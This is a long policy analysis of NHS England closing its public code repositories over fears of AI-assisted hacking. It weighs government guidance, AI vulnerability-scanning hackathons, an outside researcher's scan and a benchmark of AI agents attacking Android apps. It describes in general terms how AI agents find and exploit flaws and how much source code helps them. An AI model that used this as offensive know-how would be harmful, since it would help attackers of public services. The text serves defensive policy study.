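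His reasons were practical. Many people in an army know its cipher method, and the enemy may capture the equipment or bribe a clerk. An army whose security depends on the method must then invent a new one and teach it to everybody, while an army that relies on the key only has to change the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced the rule to the assumption that "the enemy knows the system".

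The critics can fairly apply this to the NHS, where the source code corresponds to the cipher method and the passwords and access tokens to the key. NHS England can replace a leaked password in minutes, but rewriting a booking service could take years. Employees and contractors have to read the code to do their work, and strangers already have copies of much of what NHS England published. A service is badly designed if it is safe only until an attacker reads its code.

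But Kerckhoffs's rule is advice to designers, and it doesn't cover what NHS England should do with a service that already falls short of it. A good cipher is small enough to describe in a few pages, and experts may then attack it for years, as they did before the US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. A web service may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, many of them in components from elsewhere, and its team may change it every week. It almost certainly has undiscovered flaws, so an attacker who obtains the code may well benefit.

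The rule also does not imply that publishing a system makes it safer. An army whose cipher met all six requirements could still sensibly keep its cipher machines locked up.

Näder's word "debunked" therefore fits obscurity as the main protection, but it is too strong for obscurity used as a short delay on top of other protections. A team that fixes a flaw in a private copy before announcing it relies on obscurity for a few days, and GDS has allowed this practice since at least 2017. The value of a longer closure depends on how much it slows attackers and whether NHS England uses the time for repairs.

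The FSFE would rather NHS England manage its secrets properly, handle reports of flaws, keep components up to date, review code and build several layers of defence. This is good advice, but NHS England could follow it with its repositories private. Official advice since the order has been similar. According to Kimmich and John, the NCSC published guidance in June on attacks that reach an organisation through the software components it uses. The NCSC recommended keeping an inventory of those components, scanning them and securing the systems that build and distribute software, but it did not recommend making source code private.

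### Whether more readers find more bugs

The critics' other security argument is that open code gets more scrutiny. The best-known version comes from the American programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in his 1997 essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The idea is that people know different things, so a bug that baffles the programmer who wrote it may be obvious to someone who has seen a similar one.

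Baw told Digital Health News that people sometimes report and fix errors in the web's open source infrastructure within hours. He contrasted this with Horizon, the Post Office accounting system built by Fujitsu, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 sub-postmasters. Horizon's code was closed, and Baw said that even in court the two sides could not always work out what had gone wrong. He believes someone would have found the faults much sooner if the code had been open.

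That may be too hopeful, because some Fujitsu staff knew about bugs in Horizon for years. Open code would not have forced them to speak up, but the defendants' experts could have examined it. Horizon is more useful to the NHS as an example of software that ruined lives without any hacker. Näder listed vaccination and screening among the services whose code is no longer public. If a program wrongly left some patients off an invitation list, they could miss a diagnosis, and an outside reader of the code might notice the mistake. In SDLC-8, NHS England considered what attackers might learn from its code but not the harm that bugs could cause without an attacker.

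The usual objection to Raymond is that most open code has very few readers. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open source program that protected connections to a large share of the world's websites, for two years before researchers found it in 2014. Only a handful of people maintained OpenSSL, though millions depended on it. An internal NHS tool for managing clinic times will attract far less interest, and if nobody outside the NHS ever reads its code, closing it loses no scrutiny.

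AI makes this objection much weaker. A volunteer can now have a capable model read hundreds of repositories that no human outsider would have bothered with. Harbuz's non-profit did something similar in the spring, when it needed special access to Mythos.

Criminals can do the same, and they need only one usable flaw. A volunteer's report helps only once NHS England has read it, checked that it is not a false alarm and fixed the problem. When finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly the owner can fix them. If NHS England lacks the staff to maintain its open source software, as the anonymous source said in December, many good reports could just lengthen its list of known flaws.

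NHS England can also use an AI model to check its own private code, which makes outside readers less necessary. Government departments found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities at hackathons where they tested the leading AI models, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. Kimmich and John want governments to invest in this kind of defence instead of closing code. They note that the European Commission's July action plan also encouraged organisations to use AI to find and fix flaws faster. Neither recommendation requires the code to be public.

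Outside readers are still useful when a code's owner doesn't check it for flaws, or finds them and does nothing. They also cost NHS England nothing until they report a flaw. A supplier that builds its product on NHS code has its own reasons to test that code, and it may use a different model or know about a weakness unknown to NHS staff. The many-readers argument is therefore strongest for code that other organisations reuse. For an obscure internal tool, it depends on a volunteer taking an interest and on NHS England having someone free to deal with any flaws they report.

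### The Covid-19 contact-tracing app

Eden's main precedent is the contact-tracing app that the NHS released during the pandemic. He wrote that NHSX published the code as soon as the public could download the app, and also published the architecture and documentation, the kind of detail that worried NHS England in SDLC-8. The app was also an attractive target, and Eden said hostile powers studied it closely. By his account, the open code caused "zero security incidents".

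In May 2020, while the NHS was testing an early version of its contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, the independent security researchers Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague examined the published code and reported several weaknesses. The NCSC acknowledged their findings. This is the kind of scrutiny the critics have in mind, although few NHS projects are famous enough to attract it.

One app with a clean record is weak evidence about a thousand other repositories. Even if publishing the code led to an attack on one such app in ten, the other nine would still have clean records. The app also had advantages that most NHS software lacks. Security specialists paid it close attention from the start, and the version released nationally kept the record of a person's contacts on their own phone, so there was no central store to steal.

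The record of all NHS England's public code would be more informative. NHS England did not mention any attack that began with a public repository, either in SDLC-8 or in its press statement, although it had good reason to. That suggests publishing code was fairly safe when attackers had to read it themselves. It is much weaker evidence about attackers with a model like Mythos. Eden's precedent is good evidence against the view that publishing a sensitive service's code is reckless in itself, but NHS England argued that AI had changed the risk.

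### How much closure the critics would accept

In April, before the order, Eden (2026) wrote in *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?* that the owners of open source projects should not close them all. He argued that AI companies and archivists had copied the code long ago, so "closing now doesn't meaningfully protect you".

That reasoning applies to any repository that has been public for a while, including one with a serious flaw. It doesn't apply to new code, and Eden doesn't seem to want all new code published. When he quoted the government's Service Standard against NHS England in May, he included its exceptions for unannounced policies and for code that protects against fraud, without objecting to them. He also acknowledged that AI scanners might increase the risk somewhat, but he called closing everything a "gross overreaction".

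The FSFE takes much the same position. It objected to a "blanket shift" and mentioned the narrow exceptions in government guidance without criticising them. But it also said that withdrawing published code "is not an effective security measure", which leaves little room for doing so on security grounds.

Kimmich and John would allow more. They support closing particular code for a limited time if the owner first writes a threat model for it. If Harbuz had reported a serious flaw in a booking service, for example, their approach would let NHS England hide that service's code for a few weeks while engineers fixed it. Eden could rightly reply that anyone with an old copy would still have the flawed code. But hiding the repository would at least stop newcomers from finding the flaw there, and it would do little harm if it ended on time.

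These differences matter for a small number of repositories that run live services. For the rest, the critics agree that code should remain open by default, and that a team with a harmless style guide should be able to publish it without asking anyone.

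## The Government Digital Service's rule: open unless a specific harm can be shown

On 14 May 2026, three days after NHS England's deadline for making repositories private, GDS published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. Technology leaders in the civil service had raised concerns about publishing code, according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*. GDS told them to keep publishing, but it accepted that public code gives attackers some help and listed conditions that a public body must meet before it publishes.

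GDS wrote that publication can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may increase the effect. It considers this a minor advantage for attackers compared with the flaws themselves and how long their owner takes to fix them. Suppose a booking service runs an outdated login component with a known flaw. An attacker who reads the source code might notice the component within an hour, while one who has to probe the service from outside might need a week. Both would get in if the team took three months to replace the component, but only the first would if it took two days. The times are invented, but GDS puts repair first for this reason: hiding the code delays attackers, which helps only if the team fixes the flaw before they find it.

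### The four recommendations

GDS wants public bodies to bring every publicly accessible system up to a minimum standard and to keep code open by default. If they close any code, they should write down why. They should also fix flaws faster in both open and closed code by setting deadlines for patches, automating the tracking of outside components and having people ready to respond to reported problems.

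Both GDS and NHS England allow exceptions, but they differ in which decision a team must justify. Under SDLC-8, a team must show an exceptional need to publish even a harmless style guide, whereas the GDS rule lets a team close the code for a booking service only if it can show how publication would lead to harm. Nobody has good figures for that harm, so in most cases teams will end up following the default.

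GDS also spelled out what the case for an exception must contain, which neither SDLC-8 nor the older Service Standard does. It requires a short threat model that states who the attacker is, what publication adds and how harm would realistically follow. The exception must be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved.

Saif Abed wanted NHS England to publish a threat assessment, which would have served a similar purpose to the threat model GDS asks for. But GDS wants the threat model before any code is closed, whereas Abed was content for NHS England to close its code first.

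### Six considerations against general closure

GDS adds six considerations for leaders tempted to close everything. Some match points critics had already made: defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, outside readers may spot problems early, and closed code becomes harder to reopen. GDS also warns that a private repository can give a team a false sense of security, so it feels less pressure to fix problems. That is plausible, but GDS offers no evidence for it, and a team could equally use the privacy to make repairs.

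A capable attacker may also still have the code after its owner withdraws it, because someone has copied it. GDS says only that closure "may not" remove access. Kimmich and John go further than GDS when they summarise this as saying that such code "cannot be effectively hidden", though that is probably true of popular repositories.

Finally, GDS fears that the precedent would undermine shared standards and the reuse of code across government. AI models are getting better at reading everyone's code, so any public body could give NHS England's reason for closing its repositories. At least one department has since done the opposite of NHS England. In September the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government announced that it had published the code of its system for managing data from the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme. *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* (Stevens,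 2026) acknowledged that some code may need to stay private for security reasons, but the ministry did not treat this as a reason to keep the whole system's code private.

### The minimum standard

The standard has seven items. Every repository needs a named owner accountable for the code, the outside components it depends on and how long it will be supported. GDS suggests recording the owner in a CODEOWNERS file, which GitHub can use to ask the right people to review a change. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, with clear instructions, a mailbox that somebody reads and a process for deciding which reports are genuine and urgent.

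Teams must keep secrets out of the code and have controls that stop anyone from adding one by mistake. They must also remove internal server addresses, administrators' entry points and security thresholds if publishing them would make an attack materially easier. These requirements address part of NHS England's concern about configuration detail, but not details that are revealing only when combined.

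GDS also asks for evidence of secure design. The team should have thought through likely attacks, chosen safe default settings and given each part of the system only the access it needs. For example, a page that shows available appointment slots should not be able to read medical notes. If it can, a small flaw in the page becomes a serious one. GDS warns that good routine maintenance cannot make up for such a design.

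The automated checks keep outside components up to date, scan for known flaws and stray passwords, and protect the main version of the code. They should stop anyone from overwriting its history or adding changes that fail the tests. The team must also have deadlines for patching flaws rated critical or high, and be able to show that it meets them. GDS doesn't set these deadlines, so a public body could technically comply by setting long ones.

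The last item covers code that nobody maintains. The owner must mark it clearly and archive it, and any service that still runs on it must shut down unless someone can patch it. This could affect most of NHS England's public code, which seems to be old or finished. Under the GDS rule, much of it could stay readable as archived code, as long as any live service that depends on it has an owner.

GDS says the standard adds no new security expectations, and Kimmich and John agree. They point out that a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has covered ownership, responding to flaws and handling secrets since February 2022. NHS England therefore can't fairly complain that GDS changed the rules after the closure. But GDS did not say how many public repositories met the standard when it published the list, and teams may not have met these expectations even though they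 were long-standing.

### Why a private repository does not make up for a missing item

GDS says making code private is "not an appropriate mitigation" for a lack of ownership, patching capability or operational assurance. If NHS England hid the code of an abandoned booking service, the service would still be online with the same flaws and no owner. Hiding a repository that contains a password isn't enough either. The team has to replace the password, because someone may have copied it.

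GDS is also worried about underinvestment. A manager short of staff can close a repository in minutes at almost no cost, which makes the shortage harder to see. GDS calls closure a warning sign when it replaces investment in design, ownership and repair.

If a system falls below the minimum standard, the team's leaders have to find the staff to fix it, often by sharing a maintenance service with other teams, or shut it down and archive its code. They may use the exception rule only once the system meets the standard.

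Kimmich and John write that NHS England used closure "to paper over maintenance debt". The evidence for that is thin, since only an anonymous source has spoken of too little capacity. The criticism that NHS England closed code across the board without publishing a threat model for any of it is better supported.

### The exception test on three invented repositories

GDS gives no worked examples, so the three repositories below are invented. Each is assumed to meet the minimum standard. GDS also sets no review interval, so the dates are illustrative and assume that the teams apply the test on 1 December 2026.

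The first repository is a library of web-page components, such as buttons, date fields and error messages. A likely attacker is a fraudster who wants to build a fake NHS page and collect passwords. Publishing the code gives the fraudster almost nothing new, because they can already copy the components that every visitor's browser downloads. A more ambitious attacker might try to slip malicious code into the library so that it spreads to every website that uses it. That would be serious, but it requires permission to change the library, which public access to the code doesn't give. The repository should stay open. There is no exception to renew, but the team should check by 1 December 2027 that the library still has an owner, or sooner if someone adds code that runs on NHS servers.

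The second repository holds the code behind a published monthly count of patients with certain diseases in each district. The program reads patient records from a private database, counts them and makes small random changes to the low numbers, so that nobody can recognise the only patient in a village. Most of the code would not help someone trying to learn a neighbour's diagnosis, because it describes how to count and contains no records. But programs often generate random changes from a starting number called a seed. If the seed were in the repository, an attacker could reproduce the random changes, subtract them and recover the true count.

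That is a specific and realistic path to harm, but it depends on one number, the seed. The team should treat the seed as a secret and store it elsewhere, which the minimum standard requires anyway. The verdict is to publish the rest of the code, with a review on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the method changes. Näder lists code used to produce health statistics among the withdrawn material. Some of it may contain a similar problem, but under the GDS rule NHS England would have to identify the problem before closing the code, and removing a line or two would often be enough.

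The third is a service that detects prescription fraud by checking pharmacies' claims for payment. Suppose it flags any pharmacy whose claims for an expensive drug rise by more than 30% in a month. A dishonest owner who reads the code can add enough false claims to raise the total by 29% and collect the money without breaking into any system. Publishing the code reveals the threshold the owner must stay under, and the health service loses money as a direct result.

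Here the team should close the detection rules and thresholds but publish the rest, such as the login page and the code that imports claims, if it can separate the two. The exception should end on 1 June 2027 unless the team shows that the rules would still help a fraudster. This agrees with the older government guidance, which exempted algorithms that detect fraud. The pharmacy owner only has to find one number, so the decision has little to do with AI.

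The test is harder to apply to the code that worried NHS England most, which runs live services and may contain undiscovered flaws. The team behind a booking service can name a ransomware gang as the attacker and explain that publishing the code would speed up the gang's search for flaws, but it can't describe the path to harm, because that depends on an unknown flaw. If the possibility of such a flaw were enough, every live service would qualify for an exception and little would be left of the default. GDS evidently doesn't intend that, since it asks for a "specific, credible route to harm" and relies on quick repairs for everything else.

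The combination problem also falls outside the test, because each team would examine only its own repository. NHS England could address this by writing one threat model for a group of connected services, which the GDS text does not rule out. It would then have to name those services and could close only their repositories.

### Gaps in the guidance

GDS attributes its main claim, that unfixed weaknesses are the primary driver of risk, to "user research". In government digital work, this usually means interviewing or observing people who use a service. If GDS interviewed technology staff, its evidence is their opinion of what causes break-ins, not a study of break-ins. GDS doesn't say whom it asked, how many people took part or what they said.

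GDS also gives no figure for how much attackers gain from open code, calling the gain modest and "usually incremental". It accepts that the gain exists and may grow, but its argument depends on the gain staying small. If AI made source code several times more useful to attackers, the same reasoning could favour closing the code of many live services. GDS doesn't say how large the gain would have to be for it to change its mind.

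Read literally, the rule also requires code that is already public and fails the minimum standard to stay open until somebody repairs or retires the system, because a system must meet the standard before its team can use the exception rule to close the code. This is awkward because GDS says that publication helps attackers especially where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. The number of such systems is unlikely to be small, since Kobie reported in November that the security firm ControlPlane had found problems in two thirds of the 349 public sector codebases it scanned.

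This may not matter much for a team that will take months to fix anything, because hiding the code would gain it too little time. But it does matter for a team that has just learned of a severe flaw and can repair it in two weeks, but has no named owner for the code or no patching deadlines. Preparing the fix in a private copy doesn't hide the flawed public version. A better rule would let such a team close its repository for those two weeks if it had a dated repair plan.

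Retiring a system is the surest way to remove the danger, but it is often a poor option for a health service. In October the government ordered dozens of official websites offline after warnings about a flaw (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that this was to protect data. An attacker can't break into a website that is switched off, but could still attack one that is running with its code hidden. Switching off a hospital booking system, however, would stop patients from making appointments, which is the kind of disruption NHS England wants to prevent.

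GDS did not name NHS England, but it referred to "recent public reporting about organisations restricting access to public repositories", and the timing leaves little doubt about which organisation it meant. GDS never said whether temporarily closing all repositories could count as an exception. Its criteria suggest not, since an exception has to be narrow and rest on a threat model.

GDS does not appear to have revised the guidance since May. Kimmich and John discussed the same recommendations in September, and Näder still relied on the guidance in late November. By then AI models were considerably better at attacking systems than the ones GDS considered in the spring, so its description of the attacker's advantage as modest should be reassessed.

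### What the NCSC has said about closing repositories

The NCSC appears to have made no public statement about NHS England's closure, and its public advice since then gives no sign that it favours closing repositories. In 2019 it called the risks of coding in the open insignificant and, according to NHSX, believed that working in the open encourages good security practice and lets other departments contribute security patches. UKAuthority reported that the NCSC also reviewed an older set of GDS documents on open code. The May guidance links to several pieces of NCSC advice but doesn't mention any NCSC review or endorsement.

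The NCSC's advice in 2026 has mostly been about fixing vulnerabilities. On 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse warned of a wave of patches that would affect proprietary software as well as open source, Computer Weekly reported. The NCSC also reissued its guidance on managing vulnerabilities that day. The guidance's first principle is to install updates by default, according to SQ Magazine.

In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, made a point close to GDS's main claim. He blamed the growing danger on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne's agreement gives the claim more weight than unspecified user research does, though he didn't address whether hiding source code would slow attackers down. Experts had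 not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding.

The NCSC sounded more urgent on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that AISI has built. Haigh (2026), in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, wrote that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for all organisations. The NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice on exposure most naturally refers to systems that people can reach over the internet, and a booking service stays reachable when its code is hidden, though NHS England might read it as support for private repositories. The NCSC's last known assessment of open code itself dates from 2019, and it has not said publicly whether AI has changed that view.

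## What AI tools found in the government's public code

NHS England closed its code because it assumed AI models could find serious flaws in it. During 2026, government security teams and an outside researcher tested that assumption on public code from across government and found many flaws. None of the main figures is specific to NHS England, so they only suggest what its code might contain.

### The GC3 hackathons

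The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the NCSC runs jointly with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, organised the first exercise. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met in person each week and used leading AI models to scan public repositories, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, according to GC3's June 2026 case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

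The teams could start quickly because the code was public. Departments had checked it before publishing it, so they could send it to AI companies with little further review, whereas private code would have needed more vetting first.

The worst flaws could have let an attacker get past a login, see private data or run commands on a government machine. Departments fixed all the critical flaws, and GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. GC3 did not say how many were critical or how the teams had looked for signs of exploitation. If the teams relied on system logs, they could rule out only attacks that the logs would have recorded.

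GC3's longest example involved an old automated process attached to the repository of an important digital service. An outsider could have made the process run commands of their choice by posting on the repository's public page. They might then have stolen access tokens and tampered with the project, which outsiders can normally read but not change.

This example supports NHS England's decision better than most. The outsider could post there only because the repository was public, so making it private would have blocked that attack instead of just hiding the flaw. But repairing the automated process would also have blocked it, and the code could have stayed public.

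### How the teams searched

GC3 let the teams build their own tools. One team passed each repository through a chain of six AI agents, which are models set up to do a task with little supervision. Each agent challenged the work of the one before. One agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line of the results and dealt with the false alarms.

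Another team started with ordinary scanners, which look for known patterns such as passwords left in the code and outdated components. A model then read the code, using the scanners' results as leads and standard catalogues of software weaknesses as a guide. It tried to combine separate findings into a route an attacker could follow, and checked whether each finding was valid.

A third team wrote five Skills (reusable instructions) for Anthropic's Claude. The Skills condensed an audit of hundreds of services into checks that staff could run the same way on any repository.

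NHS England's fear that a model could combine details from different places had no evidence behind it in April. It now has some, and the closest public evidence is the attempt to join findings into a route. GC3 reported that models traced vulnerabilities from one service to another, which traditional scanners can't do, and connected technical details with what a service was meant to do. It didn't say how many such cases there were, or whether any of them combined details that were harmless on their own.

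How the teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose. When a team had divided the job into small, well-defined tasks, many leading and near-leading models scanned code about equally well, so an attacker didn't have to wait for a model like Mythos Preview. But the best findings still depended heavily on people who could break the problem down and knew how the services fitted together, so a criminal with a good model and little expertise would probably have done worse than these teams.

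Human checking was the bottleneck because the agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. Poorly targeted searches wasted tokens on unimportant code, and poor filtering left security staff, who were already stretched, to sort through the results. Confirmed flaws then joined the usual queue for repair. GC3 thought AI could help write the fixes, but people would still have to prioritise and review them.

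### What £32 a finding leaves out

The departments spent £13,000 on AI model usage, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. This excludes the cost of staff time spent building the tools, attending the sessions, checking the results and making the repairs.

GC3 gave no figure for staff time, but even a modest amount would raise the total considerably. If each of the nine organisations sent three people for one day a week over four weeks, they would have spent 108 working days on the sessions. At an assumed £400 a day, that time would cost £43,200 and raise the cost per finding to about £138, excluding the cost of fixes.

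A finding is a weakness that someone thought worth recording, and it may not be exploitable. Some of the 407 were already known and contained by other protections. For example, an attacker can exploit a page that doesn't properly check what users type into it only if they can reach the page, nothing else blocks the input, and a live service still runs that version of the code. The share of findings that meet such conditions is unknown, but if it were one in ten, the token cost per exploitable flaw would be about £320.

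An attacker doesn't have to repair anything or write up 407 problems, and one usable flaw may be enough. They would still need to test that flaw and build a working exploit, which the £32 doesn't cover either. But the search itself is cheap by any of these figures, and few criminal gangs would find £13,000 an obstacle.

### More than 1,300 findings in 18 departments

GC3 planned a second phase with more departments and models, and wanted to include closed code. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 12 October, reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to "find and address" a larger total of 1,352 vulnerabilities, in 548 repositories belonging to 18 departments. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented this total as a revelation on 1 December 2026, although ministers had given it to Parliament seven weeks earlier.

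The total therefore covers both pilots. A Cabinet Office press release issued the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), linked to the hackathon case study when it described the pilots. The 1,352 probably include the original 407, which would leave about 945 for the second phase.

Neither the minister nor the press release said whether the second phase covered closed code. It may well have done, since GC3 had planned to include it, but without separate figures for open and closed repositories, nobody can use the 1,352 figure to compare them.

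The number of serious flaws is also unknown. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, pointed out that the government published no breakdown by severity or department. So it isn't possible to tell whether any of the code came from the health service. Chapman also mentioned a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed digital service. This may be the flaw GC3 described in June.

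The government says that departments have fixed every critical vulnerability and that there is no evidence anyone exploited any of the vulnerabilities found. It has been less specific about the rest. Narayan wrote that the pilots had helped "address" all 1,352, which could mean repairing a flaw, putting another protection in front of it, or accepting a small risk. The Cabinet Office called them "potential" vulnerabilities, so some may not have been real flaws.

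If the second phase also cost £32 a finding, the two pilots spent about £43,000 on tokens, or £79 per repository. The four NHS-related organisations that the FSFE followed seem to have had about 1,050 public repositories in the spring. At that rate, scanning them all would have cost NHS England roughly £83,000, which a national health service could afford.

Dealing with the results would have been harder. The pilots produced about 2.5 findings per repository, so 1,050 repositories would yield roughly 2,600. If each finding took half a day to check, five people would need about 260 working days, compared with 210 days to review the repositories by hand if each person reviewed one a day. The real number would probably be lower, because much of the NHS code is documentation or page design, and the team could begin with live services. But NHS England would still have needed skilled staff to use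 the AI tools' results.

The government seems to have reached a similar view of the costs. Chapman reported that it has allocated another £24 million to extend the programme. That is more than 1,800 times what the hackathons spent on tokens. The extension will cover many more systems, so the sums aren't directly comparable, but tokens are unlikely to be the main expense.

### ControlPlane's scan of 349 codebases

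Unlike the government teams, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security firm ControlPlane, had no inside knowledge or official support when he scanned 349 codebases that 33 public sector organisations had published. He used Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which anyone could pay to use, and found problems in about two thirds of the codebases, Kobie reported in November, citing an article in WIRED.

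About 230 of the 349 codebases, or two thirds, had flaws, but most of those probably had no serious ones. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws. If the total was close to 100, fewer than half of the affected codebases could have contained one.

The worst problem Kobie described was at the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. It had published code on GitHub that contained a credential for Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing logins. Anyone could have read the credential there for 18 months. ControlPlane confirmed with a single request that it still worked, and said it gave access to every site the organisation kept on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing documents.

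This is stronger evidence than an ordinary finding because the researcher showed that the danger was real. A valid credential works for whoever holds it, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to break anything or use an advanced model. Ordinary scanners have looked for stray passwords for years, and one of the hackathon teams ran such a scanner before it used any AI. The Planning Inspectorate had also broken the rule against storing secrets, which *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* applies to private repositories as well as public ones.

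It isn't clear whether the 349 codebases included any NHS code, so the two-thirds figure can't be used as an estimate for NHS England. It isn't a reliable estimate for the rest of the public sector either, unless Nesbitt-Smith chose the codebases at random. A researcher who started with live services, for example, would find more problems than one who started with style guides.

ControlPlane also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells security services, including support for OpenBao, a program that stores secrets outside the code. A study full of leaked credentials is good publicity for OpenBao. But the company has no obvious reason to want government code closed, since much of its business depends on open source software. After Anthropic announced Mythos, ControlPlane's John Kjell wrote that open source was resilient and that the basics of security mattered more than ever.

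### What each side can take from the results

NHS England was right that public code contained serious flaws that AI could find. Since the hackathons, it is no longer credible to argue that government code was too obscure or too well checked for that. GC3 reported that public code had already passed "extensive prepublication scrutiny", yet nine organisations found critical weaknesses in their own public code within a month.

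The ControlPlane study also makes the danger seem more immediate than it did in April. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz's non-profit had used special access to Mythos to find flaws in NHS software. By November a researcher could find serious flaws across dozens of public bodies with models that anyone, including a criminal, could buy.

For the critics, the best part of the evidence is that an outsider found the problems. Nesbitt-Smith could read the 33 organisations' code without a contract or permission. When the government asked public bodies to publish code, it hoped outsiders would help improve it, and Kobie presented Nesbitt-Smith's work as an example of this. If the Planning Inspectorate's repository had been private, he could not have found the credential there, and it might have stayed in the code for much longer than 18 months.

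That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a credential in a private repository is also much less dangerous. The 18-month delay also weakens the critics' case. Anyone could have reported the credential during that time, but it still worked when ControlPlane tested it. Publication had exposed it to attackers for a year and a half before an outside reader was of any benefit.

The hackathons are better evidence for the critics. Government teams found the flaws themselves, and departments fixed the critical ones without needing to close the code first. GC3 accepted that attackers could exploit the visibility of open code, but said that openness also reduced duplicated work and made code cleaner and easier to maintain. It didn't recommend closing repositories, even after seeing all 407 findings.

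NHS England could argue that it lacked the staff to do the same across a thousand repositories, and the estimate above gives that argument some support. But it would have needed those staff anyway, because hiding code doesn't fix its flaws and AI models can attack some systems without seeing their code. The hackathons therefore support NHS England's alarm about AI hacking more than its decision to close the repositories.

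### The missing comparison with closed code

Every finding that anyone has clearly tied to a type of repository came from public code. Public code looks unusually unsafe only because that is where people looked.

The government's closed code may contain more passwords and careless shortcuts than its public code, if departments really do check code thoroughly before publishing it. It could also be better, if departments give their most sensitive systems to their best engineers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport asked the University of Greenwich to review what researchers know about the security of open source software and AI. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* screened 14,561 academic records and kept 43. A literature review can't replace a direct test of the government's own code.

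The simplest test would be to scan open and closed repositories with the same model and instructions, and have the same people check the results. The test would need to compare similar services, such as two live booking services, and count only the findings that are exploitable flaws. If the second phase did include closed code, the government may already have most of the data. Publishing one total for open repositories and one for closed repositories would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

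Even a fair comparison would not show what happens to code after an organisation hides it. Departments may keep a system closed because it is old and badly built, in which case its flaws are not evidence of the effect of secrecy. NHS England is better placed to find out, because by late November it had withdrawn about a third of these repositories and left the rest public. It could scan similar live services in both groups, record the flaws, and scan them again six months later. If the teams with private code had fixed a smaller share of their flaws, that would support GDS's warning that privacy reduces the pressure to fix them, while an equal share would allow NHS England to dismiss that objection.

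## What source code gives an attacker, and whether withdrawing it helps

Researchers have tested AI agents on the same phone apps with and without the source code, but nobody has published a comparison of AI attacks on open and closed government code. The app results and the attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that source code helps an attacker, but that many attacks succeed without it. Withdrawing published code may not remove that advantage, because other people have copies.

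### Finding flaws with source code and without it

Suppose a booking service gives each appointment a number, and a programmer forgot to make it check that the patient asking for appointment 5012 is the one who booked it. Someone with the source code can find the mistake by following a request through the program. The program receives the number, looks up the appointment and sends it back, and no line of code checks who booked it. An AI model can repeat this search for every kind of request the service accepts.

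Someone without the code can still probe the live service. They can log in as a patient, change the appointment number in a request and see whether a stranger's appointment comes back. This can reveal simple mistakes, but the attacker sees only the service's replies and has to guess what to try. If the access check fails only for patients who have cancelled twice and then changed GP, thousands of guesses could miss a flaw that someone reading the code carefully might find.

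Fuzzing automates the guessing by feeding the target huge amounts of random or malformed input and recording what makes it crash. It is good at finding memory errors, where a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it. It usually misses flaws like the forgotten check, because they don't cause a crash.

Attackers can also take apart a compiled program, the form a computer runs. Compiling removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. A decompiler turns the result back into something like source code, but a function once called "check patient identity" may now have only a number. The attacker also needs a copy of the program. Anyone can download a phone app, but the main part of a website runs on its owner's servers and isn't sent to visitors. So for most online services, an outsider without the source can only probe and fuzz.

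The NHS can't detect an attacker reading source code on their own computer, and the attacker may be able to run a private copy of the service to practise on. An attacker without the code who has to send thousands of odd requests to the real service may show up in its logs. This is a good technical argument for closing the repositories, provided somebody is watching the logs.

### A test on 13 phone apps

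*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of attacks with and without source code. It tested five AI agents on attacking 13 open source Android apps. In some runs the agent had only the compiled app, with its internal names scrambled, and in others it also had the source code. The agent played either a malicious app on the victim's phone or a remote attacker with an ordinary account on the app's server. The agent had two hours and could submit one exploit.

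The researchers then replayed the exploit and ran hidden checks to see whether it had done harm. One of the apps, Home Assistant, reports a phone's location to a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the phone arrives. The check for that app tested whether the exploit had changed the recorded location. One agent did so through a previously unreported flaw.

The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 cases (28.8%) without the source code and 41 of 125 (32.8%) with it, a difference small enough to be luck. In each case, one agent had two tries at attacking one app in one role.

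Source code made a bigger difference to which flaws the agents found. They found 17 distinct flaws with it and 12 without it, including seven they found only with the source and two they found only without it. An app's owner has to worry about every flaw, so those seven are better evidence for hiding code than the success rates are.

The success rates may also understate the value of source code because they include two agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes refused to continue. A criminal would choose a model that doesn't refuse. One of these agents refused in 25% of its runs and the other in 42%, and they did no better with the source than without it. The other three agents succeeded in 21 of 75 cases (28%) without the source and 26 (35%) with it.

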